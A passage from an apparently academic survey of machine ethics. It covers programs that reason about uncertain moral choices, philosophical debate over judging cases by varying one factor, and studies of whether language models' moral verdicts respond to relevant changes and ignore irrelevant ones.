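Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. For every possible outcome, the program starts with an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. It then looks for objections from the outcomes of other actions. If action A could lead to outcome *x*, and action B to outcome *y*, then *x* gives a successful objection to *y* when both of these conditions hold:

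- By some moral standard, *y* is worse than *x*.
- By the same standard, B had worse prospects than A at the time of the choice.

The program chooses an action if no objection to any of its outcomes succeeds. If there is no such action, it adds up the probabilities of each action's unobjectionable outcomes and picks the action with the highest total.

The main example is a university library that runs itself. A student logs on the night before a test. Library records show that everyone else on the course borrowed the same book, so the book is probably useful. The dilemma is whether the system should recommend it, even though this uses the other students' data without their consent.

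If the system recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without, and there is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If the system ignores the book, the chance of passing is 0.3. Recommending therefore gives a chance of passing of

(0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54.

Suppose first that only passing matters. The program then recommends the book. If the system ignores the book and the student fails, someone can fairly object that recommending it would have given the student a better chance. That objection doesn't work if the system recommends the book and the student still fails, because ignoring the book would have made a pass less likely.

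Kolker and colleagues then add a penalty for the other students finding out. The expected values below follow from their probabilities, with a pass worth 1.

| Value of others finding out | Recommend | Ignore | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |

The last choice is close, because the answer changes when the chance of discovery is 4.8%. If the chance were 4% instead of 5%, recommending would score 0.34 and the program would choose it. The program also accepts verbal estimates from a scale devised for intelligence reports, but these are too coarse to help here, since "almost certainly not" covers everything from 2% to 12%.

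A user can also change the moral standards. Kolker and colleagues return to the version in which only passing matters and add a duty not to misuse personal data. Recommending the book always breaks this duty, so all its outcomes are open to objection. Ignoring the book is open to the old objection only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The total is therefore 0.3 for ignoring the book and 0 for recommending it, so the program ignores it. They describe this as a moral dilemma because both actions are open to objection.

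Some goods seem too different to trade against each other at any exchange rate, so the program lets users put them in separate classes. If a holiday is in a higher class than apples, no number of apples outweighs it. The drawback is that even a tiny chance of something in the higher class outweighs the certainty of something in the lower one. If the other students' anger were in a higher class than passing the test, a one-in-a-million chance of discovery would stop the recommendation.

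The 2023 program relies on its user to find the possible outcomes and supply their probabilities. Hansson suggests concentrating on the likely developments that would be hardest to defend. For Victor, an obvious one is that he stays silent, makes a mistake and loses the client a house. The program also assumes that everyone agrees on the facts at the time of the choice. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with Atkinson and Bench-Capon's approach, which allows arguments about whether Carla has money.

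Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) automated part of the user's work in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. The user describes the possible states, the actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A planning algorithm then combines the actions into plans and works out their possible outcomes.

They tested it on Hal and Carla. Hal's next delivery of insulin is 200 minutes away, and in every ten minutes without insulin he has a 60% chance of dying. Carla's risk without hers is 10%. Hal can wait, go to Carla's house, search it, leave a large or small sum of money, take the insulin or go home. He also has a 20% chance of being caught.

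If Hal's survival and Carla's have equal priority, the program selects the plan in which Hal steals the insulin, because he is in much greater danger. The probabilities of the outcomes that remain open to objection add up to 0.109. Kolker and colleagues think this is because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. When they add an absolute rule against stealing, with equal priority, Hal still steals but the total rises to 0.237. If the rule permits stealing with compensation, Hal leaves the larger amount of money and the total is 0.147. If Carla's survival takes priority over everything else, Hal stays at home, since any theft would put her at some risk.

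This is more realistic than a model in which Carla either can or cannot replace her insulin. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. The results also depend on the assumed risks, which are invented in the story of Hal and Carla.

### Alternatives that nobody encoded

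Any program has to ignore most of what might have happened. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider only changes that affect a value, Holmes and Winston look for actions that would serve a character's goal, and Hansson looks for outcomes that would be hard to defend. Pereira and Saptawijaya leave the choice to the user, but they note that after a bad outcome, people tend to imagine what would have happened without whatever was abnormal, which could guide the choice.

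The habit is useful but can hide important alternatives. If Hal breaks in and Carla dies, the abnormal event is the break-in, so people readily imagine him staying away. They are less likely to imagine insulin being free, because paying for medicine is normal. But Christie objects to that, arguing that Hal's life should not depend on whether he has money.

Suppose Hal could call an ambulance. In a transition system, someone would have to add the ambulance crew and what they can do. A causal program would need a rule connecting the call with Hal's survival, and retrospection would need the probability that the crew arrives in time. A program with means-ends rules could suggest the call without an entry written for Hal if its library already contained a rule about emergencies. In every design, someone has to think of the option, although a general rule only has to be written once. A language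 model might now write such rules or suggest the options directly, if its suggestions are good enough.

| Can the user vary... | Atkinson and Bench-Capon | Pereira and Saptawijaya | Holmes and Winston | Kolker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts? | Yes, by choosing another starting state | Yes, by forcing a statement true or false | Yes, by editing the story | Yes, by editing the starting state or the probabilities |
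| Reasons? | Yes, through the values and their ranking | Only by rewriting the rules | Partly, through goals and limits on conduct | Yes, through the value of outcomes and the duties |
| Actors? | Yes, but each needs actions and values | Only by writing rules for them | Yes, by editing the story | Only as people whom the outcomes affect |
| Actions? | Yes, within the transition table | Yes, if a rule mentions them | Yes, including some missing from the story | Yes, within the list; the 2025 version also combines them into plans |
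| Outcomes? | The program derives them from the table | The program derives them from the rules | The program predicts the character's next action | Yes, several for each action, with probabilities |
| Can it find an alternative that nobody encoded? | No | No | No, but a general rule can add one that the story omits | No |

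## Does changing one factor at a time show what matters morally?

A program that can vary a case still has to draw conclusions from the variants. The obvious way is the contrast method, which means building two cases that differ in one factor, judging both, and attributing any difference in judgement to that factor. It works like a controlled experiment in which two identical plants get the same light and water, but only one gets fertiliser.

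We can vary only Victor's experience by comparing him with a version of himself who has already handled thirty such transactions, keeping the client, the fee and the stakes the same.

### Smith and Jones

The best-known use of the method comes from medical ethics. In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing, but left patients and their families free to end extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. The philosopher James Rachels attacked this position in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). A patient dying of throat cancer may suffer longer if the doctor withholds treatment than if the doctor gives a lethal injection, so letting someone die can be the crueller choice. A defender of the policy could reply that killing is still worse in itself. To test this, Rachels describes two men who each stand to gain a large inheritance if a six-year-old cousin dies.

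Smith drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones goes into the bathroom with the same plan, but sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary.

Rachels insists that the cases must be exactly alike except that Smith kills and Jones lets die, because any other difference might explain the verdicts. He judges that Jones behaved no better than Smith, and that "I only let him die" would be no defence. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance, in medicine or elsewhere. He suggests that killing seems worse because most killings people hear about are murders, while most cases they hear about of letting someone die involve doctors with humane motives.

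Philosophers have disputed both Rachels's judgement about the pair of cases and his generalisation from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports an objection by Scott Hill that the cases do not match. Jones can either kill the child or let him die, but Smith cannot merely let him die, because the child is in no danger until Smith arrives. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him anyway. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones. Not everyone will share that judgement, but Smith and Jones do have different options. A program that edits one entry in a case can easily introduce the same mismatch, because changing what someone does often changes what else they could have done.

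Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal. Suppose the child could be brought back to life, but only by killing one of the men. Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Another possibility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Trammell, is that both men's malice is so shocking that it hides a smaller difference between killing and letting die, which would make the pair of cases too insensitive a test.

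### Adding and multiplying

Shelly Kagan objects in *The additive fallacy* (1988) that even if Smith and Jones are equally bad, it may not follow that killing and letting die are equally bad elsewhere. The inference assumes that if a factor matters at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If killing adds a fixed amount of wrongness, it should add that amount in the bathroom case as well as in the hospital case. But Kagan asks why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply.

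Victor's case shows how two factors could multiply. Suppose a lawyer who has never handled this kind of transaction has a 20% chance of making a costly mistake, and one who has handled thirty has a 2% chance. The expected harm to the client is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

| Victor's past transactions | Insurance would repay any loss | The client would lose $300,000 |
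|---|---|---|
| None | 20% × $0 = $0 | 20% × $300,000 = $60,000 |
| Thirty | 2% × $0 = $0 | 2% × $300,000 = $6,000 |
| Difference | $0 | $54,000 |

Each column is a proper contrast, since only Victor's experience changes. With the uninsured client, his experience accounts for nine tenths of the expected loss, but someone who tried only the insured client would conclude that experience has no bearing on the reason about harm.

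Kagan also points out that someone could find another pair of cases, as well matched as Rachels's, in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If one pair were enough to settle whether killing is worse in general, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Kamm's version of the trolley problem is a plausible candidate. Five people are on the main track and five are on the side track, so a bystander must either let five die or kill five others. Five people die either way, but it seems clear that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

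Warren Quinn offers a reason the difference might matter here and not in the bathroom. On his view, killing is harder to justify than letting die, but an unjustified killing need not be worse than an unjustified letting die. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so the difference in standards doesn't affect their cases. If a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning children, saving that child justifies leaving the other, but it would not justify pulling a life jacket off one child to put it on the other.

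Kamm's general lesson, which she calls the Principle of Contextual Interaction, is that a property can behave differently in different contexts. Asscher (2008) applies a similar view to medicine in *The Moral Distinction Between Killing and Letting Die in Medical Cases*, arguing that the distinction matters in some cases but not in others.

### Patterns that no weights can fit

The objection so far is that factors might not add up. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, proves that some patterns of judgement cannot fit an additive model. In such a model, each factor *x* has the value 1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, and a weight *w* for how strongly it counts. Someone ought to act when the total *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is above zero.

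In one of Keeling's examples, a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth has a switch in London and another in Chicago, both up. It explodes only if the switches are in opposite positions. Two villains, who don't know about each other, each plan to flip one switch at midnight. People ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do. The total must therefore be negative when both get through, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0, and when neither does, so −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no weights can satisfy both.

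Someone who thinks reasons add up can reply that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that the villains matter only through their effect on the bomb. Keeling accepts that this is a reasonable reply. It also works for Victor's case. His experience and the client's possible loss matter through the expected harm, which may simply add to the other reasons.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how to think about value, so when values don't add up, one should look for better basic factors. If happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, Schwarz would say that the basic factor is whether people get what they deserve. This approach may save additivity as a theory, but it doesn't make contrasts between case descriptions more reliable. A description of Victor's case mentions his experience and the client's house, and a program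 would have to work out how these combine before it could find the factor whose value adds.

Keeling also offers an argument meant to withstand this reply. Sometimes one ought to act only if two factors are both present. For example, Victor has inexperience to disclose only if he is inexperienced *and* the client doesn't know it. In other cases either factor is enough, as when a surgeon should postpone an operation if the patient has an infection *or* the anaesthetist is ill. When one factor is present and the other absent, the total is either *w*₁ − *w*₂ or *w*₂ − *w*₁. One total is the negative of the other, so they fall on the same side of the threshold only if both are zero. The model can therefore represent the surgeon's case if zero counts as enough, or Victor's if it doesn't, but not both.

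A different threshold for each case would fit both patterns, but something other than the reasons themselves would then have to set each threshold. Keeling argues that no plausible modification fixes the model.

### Reasons that change sides

Multiplying by a positive number can make a reason stronger or weaker, but the reason still favours the same action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further with his *holism about reasons*, according to which a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The humour may be a reason to make the remark at a gloomy dinner, a reason against making it elsewhere, and no reason at all if the remark is offensive.

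Holists have names for the contextual features that affect whether something is a reason, or how strong a reason it is. An *enabler* allows something else to be a reason, as a receptive audience does for the joke. A *defeater* removes the reason altogether rather than outweighing it. An *intensifier* strengthens the reason, and an *attenuator* weakens it. In Victor's case, the client's ignorance is an enabler for the client's right to know, rather than a further reason to speak. The prerequisites of a dimension in HYPO work similarly.

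If holism is true, comparing two cases that differ in one factor shows what that factor does only against the background the cases share. But holism is only the claim that a factor's moral effect can vary with context, so some factors, perhaps cruelty, may still count the same way every time.

Dancy takes holism to support *particularism*, the view that morality does not depend on principles. Generalists, who defend principles, reply that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts. For example, Kant arguably held that someone's happiness is a reason to promote it only when doing so is consistent with the moral law. This is a principle, but it is also holistic. Particularists have answered that such principles would be true only by a kind of cosmic accident. Generalists deny this, and it is hard to see why a condition that explains an exception should be an accident.

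For a program, it matters most whether anyone can finish the list of conditions. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, argue that people can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters work in regular ways. If they do work that way, someone could in principle write them into a program, much as Ashley wrote HYPO's prerequisites.

Other proposals leave the list open. Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, the act is wrong. The extra clause rules out any other principle that would override this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say that lying is wrong in normal conditions, which don't include a murderer at the door or a game in which deception is part of the fun. Either version would let Josh lie to the murderer who asks for Judy's address. But a program would have to establish that it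 had overlooked nothing relevant to apply Holton's principle, and detect abnormal conditions to apply Lance and Little's.

### Judging like cases alike

Comparing a pair of cases can be useful even to someone who doubts both that moral factors simply add together and that moral principles are fixed. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe *moral consistency reasoning*, in which people who judge two similar cases differently must either find a morally relevant difference or change one of the judgements.

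*Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* (Paulo, 2019) retells their main example. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door, snow-blind and near death. The family began to nurse him, but soon realised that the Nazis would murder them if they found him there. The mother reluctantly decided to give him up. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. The idea of anyone surrendering Marius repelled her, and she could see no relevant difference between the two young men. The family decided to save Jan.

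Paulo sets out the process in five steps and applies it to an argument by Peter Singer. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but that they may spend the price of the suit on luxuries instead of feeding a starving child abroad.

1. The person has a quick, intuitive response to each case.
2. On reflection, the person notices that the cases are alike but the responses differ, and may suggest a difference that would explain this, such as distance.
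3. The person considers whether distance matters in itself. If it seems not to, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable.
4. The person revises the less convincing judgement or looks for another difference.
5. The person tests any new difference with a new case, and the process starts again.

One possible reason for judging the two cases differently is that only one person can save the drowning child, whereas many could feed the starving one. Singer tests this by adding people who stand around the pond and do nothing. If the duty to save the child remains, the presence of other possible helpers doesn't explain the difference.

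This method doesn't assume that moral factors add together, and the relevant difference can be an enabler or a defeater. It also requires less than Rachels's argument, since it tests only whether the two judgements are consistent. But it doesn't determine which judgement should change if they conflict. Jan's rescuer could have concluded that a family in Oslo should surrender Marius too. Love for her son may have helped her see what Jan's life was worth, or it may have made her underestimate the danger to everyone else. Paulo accepts the method for closely similar cases but argues that ethics also needs looser analogies and more abstract norms.

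Contrasting cases is also difficult in practice because people's judgements of invented cases can depend on the order in which they read them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this happens even to professional philosophers. Two verdicts may therefore differ because of the reading order rather than the cases themselves. Anyone who uses contrasts should at least try each pair in both orders.

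### Precedents without weights

John Horty's model of precedent lets us compare variants without assigning numerical weights to the reasons. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as building a shared ranking of reasons, one decision at a time. A later court may add to the ranking but should not contradict it.

The simpler version is the *result model*, which uses the same *a fortiori* reasoning as the police system for web shops. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives the exact condition. Let Pro(*c*) be the factors in a case *c* that favour the side that won the precedent *p*, and Con(*c*) the factors against that side. The precedent settles a new case *c* for the same side if

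Pro(*p*) ⊆ Pro(*c*) and Con(*c*) ⊆ Con(*p*).

In words, the new case has every supporting factor the precedent had, and no opposing factor the precedent lacked.

Horty's *reason model* also uses the explanation for the decision. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes the reason for a decision as a set of supporting factors that the judge considered enough to outweigh all the opposing factors in that case. The precedent then applies to a later case that has those factors, even if it lacks the earlier case's other supporting factors, as long as it adds no opposing ones.

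Suppose an ethics committee has ruled that a lawyer named Nadia had to tell her client about her inexperience. Three factors favoured telling: she had never done this kind of work, the client relied on her skill, and the client could have lost a house if she made a mistake. One factor, the fee she might lose, favoured silence. The committee gave the first two factors as its reason and did not rely on the house. This ruling has the following implications for three variants of Victor's case, each of which differs from Nadia's in one way.

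| Change from Nadia's case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| The client has also asked about Victor's experience | He must tell | He must tell |
| No house is at stake | Open | He must tell |
| An experienced colleague will check the work | Open | Open |

The first variant only strengthens the case for telling. The second lacks a factor that Nadia's case had, so the result model does not decide it, but the committee's reason still applies in full. The third adds a new reason for silence, the expert check, which the committee has never compared with anything. The committee ruled that inexperience and reliance outweigh a lost fee, but it did not rule on whether they outweigh a lost fee and an expert check together.

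The committee can therefore decide the third variant either way. If it rules that Victor must tell, it ranks inexperience and reliance above the fee and the check combined. If it instead lets him stay silent because of the check, it ranks the check above all three reasons for telling. That second ruling would also settle a later case in which a colleague checks the work and no house is at stake, as long as there is no new reason to tell.

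Past decisions can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example about trade secrets in which the plaintiff wins one case but loses a second, even though the second has more in the plaintiff's favour and less against. Under these precedents, both sides should win a third case that falls between the two. In ethics, such a conflict is a good reason to ask whether one of the decisions was a mistake or whether someone left out a factor.

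The model avoids Kagan's objection because it never adds anything up. In the table of expected losses, for example, the size of inexperience's effect varies from client to client, but inexperience never weakens the case for telling. An *a fortiori* argument requires only that the factor never weaken the case, but according to Dancy's holism, we can't take that for granted.

Keeling takes a counterexample from Horty's earlier work. Heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose a runner has decided that one hot, dry day was too unpleasant for a run. If a program lists heat and rain as separate factors against running, it will conclude that a hot, wet day must also be too unpleasant. Someone could prevent this by listing "hot and dry" as a single factor, but only after noticing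 that heat and rain interact.

### What a program can infer from a varied case

If a program changes one factor and the right verdict changes too, it is fairly safe to infer that the factor can make a difference in that setting, provided that nothing else relevant changed. It is much riskier to infer from an *unchanged* verdict that the factor doesn't matter. The factor may have favoured a different verdict, but not strongly enough to change the outcome, or something else in the case may have cancelled its effect.

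A program can apply a verdict to a stronger variant of a case if every factor that changes always counts in the same direction. It should not assume that an effect will be the same size in the variant unless it also has grounds for thinking that the factors' effects add together. The same limits apply to experiments that vary one factor in the cases given to a language model.

Changing one factor at a time can make factors that matter look irrelevant. Suppose a program starts with an experienced lawyer whose client knows his record. If the program makes the lawyer inexperienced, the client still knows his record, so he has nothing to disclose. If it instead makes the client unaware of the record, the lawyer is still experienced, so he has no inexperience to disclose. Each factor seems irrelevant, but changing both creates a duty to tell the client. Factors can also be missed when either is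 enough on its own. If a surgeon's patient has an infection and the anaesthetist is ill, removing either problem still leaves a reason to postpone the operation, so neither seems to matter.

Varying factors together requires testing more cases. With ten yes-or-no factors, a program needs 11 cases for the starting case and each single change. Testing every pair of changes adds 45, for a total of 56, which is still far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. Testing pairs would reveal the effects in both of these examples, but not an effect that appears only when three factors change at once.

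A program that cannot test every pair of factors can start with the pairs most likely to interact. It should vary the client's knowledge together with Victor's inexperience, because one determines whether the other is a reason at all. It should also vary his inexperience together with the client's possible loss, because each makes the other matter more. Any new safeguard, such as a colleague's check, should be tested together with the harm it is supposed to prevent. If the likely interactions are unknown, the program can repeat each single change in two or three very different versions of the case, such as one where the client is insured and one where the client could lose a house.

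## Do language models respond to the changes that matter and ignore the rest?

A program that varies a case also needs a way to judge the variants. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text to respond to written input, can at least attempt this. In the experiments below, researchers wrote the variants and the models only judged them, so the results don't show whether a model could have come up with the variants itself.

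A *sensitivity* test changes something morally relevant, which should be able to change the model's judgement. An *invariance* test changes something irrelevant, which should not affect it. Suppose a model advises Victor to tell his client that he has never handled this kind of transaction. Changing the description so that he has handled thirty should change the advice, but adding that he met the client on a Tuesday should not.

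A relevant change doesn't have to flip every verdict, and Kagan's additive fallacy is a reason not to infer too much from one pair of cases. Researchers therefore use many cases, or ask a model the same question many times. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary. If a model recommends silence in 10 of 100 runs before a change and in 30 of 100 afterwards, the change had an effect, even though the model still recommends telling in most runs.

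Passing one test alone proves little. A program that always prints "tell the client" will pass every invariance test. A program that tosses a coin will change its answer after about half of all relevant changes, which looks like sensitivity, but it will change its answer just as often after irrelevant ones.

Both tests also require someone to decide which changes are relevant. In these studies the researchers decide, sometimes with other people checking their decisions, and some of their choices are disputable.

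According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), early work mostly tested whether models could predict the average person's moral judgement, and a second line of research examined how flexible the models' judgements were. MoralExceptQA (2022) varied the circumstances around rules such as the ban on jumping a queue, to test whether models could predict when people would allow an exception. OffTheRails (2024) used templates to generate dilemmas that differed in, for example, whether a harm was a means or a side effect. Tests of this kind then became common, though not universal. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI-26 conference, reviewed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and mid-2025. Of these, 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, and 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated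 questions.

### Changes that should not matter

The largest of the 2026 studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026), uses posts from "Am I The Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote 2,939 posts, and four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) gave about 129,000 verdicts on the rewritten posts. These four could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or say that there was too little information. The researchers also left some posts unchanged and varied how they asked for the verdict.

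| Change | Example | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Adding that the weather was warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted | 10.8% |
| Retelling | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |
| Order of the answer | Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Place of the instructions | Moving them to the system message, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
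| No instructions | Sending only the post | 55.0% |

Some verdicts would have flipped even if the posts had not been edited. When the researchers gave each original post to a model three times, the verdicts differed in 8.3% of cases on average, so they treat the 7.5% flip rate for small edits as noise. This comparison favors the models because the 8.3% counts a post if any of the three answers differed, whereas a flip means that one new answer differed from the usual one. Measured the same way as flips, the noise would be roughly 3% to 6%, so the small edits probably had some effect.

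The figure for retellings is well above the noise, but the change in perspective doesn't account for all of it. One of the two retellings kept the first person and only removed the forum's vocabulary, so that the narrator asked "Am I at fault?" This version still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Most of the effect may therefore come from losing the forum's style, or from the new question meaning something slightly different.

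Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects verdicts more than how the story is told. Their figures do not fully establish this, because they tested the ways of asking on a smaller, balanced sample in which four verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those verdicts were by far the most stable, so the balanced sample contained more borderline cases. The 55% is also hard to interpret, because in about a fifth of those replies the model offered advice without blaming or clearing anyone. Still, it is worrying that moving the same instructions to a different place changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. Even four models that reason at length before answering changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the balanced sample.

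Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but an edit can preserve the conflict and still matter to the verdict. One "small edit" deleted a sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image. At least three of the four models changed their verdict, and a reader might well have done the same.

The persuasive cues are harder still to classify. In one post, a man's girlfriend often suffers severe anxiety after caffeine. She asks him to make her a cup of Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure, and she feels judged. The post ends by asking whether he was wrong. When the researchers replaced this ending with a statement that he did nothing wrong, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions are the same in both versions, but a man who sees nothing to apologise for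 may seem more controlling than one who asks whether he was wrong, so the new ending could count as evidence about him. The models were not simply flattering the narrator, since the change was supposed to help him.

A cleaner test adds material that has nothing to do with the dilemma. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) assembled 30 short texts and 30 pictures, split evenly between pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers placed each text before a moral question, joining the two with the word "Later". The idea comes from experiments in which people seemed more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

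One set of questions contained 687 scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 real dilemmas. For each scenario the researchers calculated

*p*(follows the rule) ÷ [*p*(follows the rule) + *p*(breaks the rule)],

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each option. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant texts lowered this figure by more than 30 percentage points on average for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. That is the study's most striking number, but it belongs to one model. Llama's score fell after pleasant and neutral texts too, so extra text of any kind seems to have disturbed it. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four models that wasn't a small open one, showed no significant effect when it judged other people's conduct. Pictures had much weaker effects than texts in the two models that could take them.

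Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the problem worse for two of them. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B's reasoning suggests that the effect arises because the model predicts what someone would do instead of deciding what to choose. After a text about an untidy roommate, its reasoning included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood and therefore likely to act badly.

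Newer and larger models look better on a different measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, July 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases. The researchers added some of the same distracting texts, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. They asked for a list of the morally relevant features rather than a verdict, and used a separate program to score how close two lists were in meaning. Lists from the plain and cluttered versions of a case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, compared with between 0.57 and 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases, depending on the model.

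This is encouraging, but it shows only that the two lists are more alike than lists about different cases. Suppose a model names eight features of Victor's case, but when clutter is added it omits the client's ignorance, the feature on which the duty depends. If the other seven features have matches at 0.9 and the client's ignorance has one at 0.6, the average is still 0.86. The clutter also changed how many features most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think this reflects how finely a model divides its answer, but they can't exclude a real change in content. A model can also list the same considerations both times but weigh them differently, and so reach a different verdict.

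### Changes that should matter

The broadest evidence on sensitivity comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026). The study tested 22 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were downloaded or queried in November 2025. It starts from 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, and varies them in up to three ways. The versions of one dilemma appear below, with the average effect of each kind of change on people in a separate survey.

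| Version | Description | Average shift in people towards breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader | |
| Added benefit | Killing him could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 8.3 points |
| Emotional cue | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas | 10.5 points |
| Close relationship | The hostages are your own family | 12.2 points |

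Sauter and Schirmer put each version to each model 60 times, with the options in both orders and the question in three wordings, since the form of a question can affect the answer. They measured the shift as the probability of breaking the rule in the variant minus the probability in the original. For most models the average shift was between 5 and 15 percentage points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. Models that rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as those that often did.

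Across the models, added benefits had the largest effect and close relationships the smallest, while the order was reversed in people. The survey was small, with 132 participants and 20 of the dilemmas, and most participants were Europeans under 35. Still, it suggests that a model can resemble people in its answers to the original dilemmas but not in how those answers shift when the dilemmas change. GPT-4o-mini matched the survey on 65% of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, a small open model, matched it on only 35%. Yet across the 20 dilemmas, the shifts caused by emotional cues correlated more strongly with the human shifts for OpenHermes (0.61) than for GPT-4o-mini (0.50).

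Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the study had no irrelevant changes for comparison. Two of the three variants make the description longer, and Shaw and colleagues' result for Llama shows that extra text alone can change a model's response. This is less of a concern for the relationship variant, which replaces "a group of hostages" with "your family" and adds almost no text.

It is also unclear which of these shifts are justified. Preventing further crimes is a new reason to kill the leader, so it should carry some weight. The screams add little, since a reader could have guessed that the hostages were terrified. Sauter and Schirmer included emotional cues because such cues are known to influence people, but that doesn't show that they should. Shaw and colleagues treat a model's response to emotional material as a fault, but their material comes from outside the dilemma. Some philosophers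 hold that people owe more to their relatives than to strangers, while others hold that every life counts equally. On the second view, a model that kills the leader only when its user's family is at risk has failed an invariance test.

Sauter and Schirmer show that developers could adjust how sensitive a model is, though they do not settle how sensitive it should be. In one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared the internal activity for dilemmas and their variants, and extracted the typical difference. Adding this difference while the model was answering made it more sensitive to the change, and subtracting it made it less sensitive. These adjustments lowered scores on general tests by one to three points.

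*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) varies how much a person loses by being honest, so its experiments are close to Truth-Teller's subject. In one dilemma, your manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. The raise ranges from $1,000 to $100,000. It plays the same role as Victor's fee, whose size Truth-Teller could not vary.

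The study, published in March 2026, covers open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, along with Gemini 3 Flash. When the open models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often as the drawbacks of honesty grew. They favoured honesty more when they wrote out their reasoning first, and longer reasoning generally strengthened the effect.

The models recommended honesty less often when more money was at stake, which shows that they responded to the amount. A larger raise is more tempting, but it would still be for someone else's work, so a model that recommended honesty whatever the amount might be judging correctly. In Victor's case, the fee would at least pay for work he would do himself.

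Yuan and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas without changing their meaning, and found that dishonest answers flipped much more often than honest ones. They take this as a sign that dishonesty is the less stable state inside the model. Part of the difference would appear anyway. If rewording made a model answer afresh, with an 80% chance of honesty each time, 80% of the dishonest answers would flip and only 20% of the honest ones. They have other evidence for their view, including measurements of the model's internal activity, but the flips alone could be explained without it.

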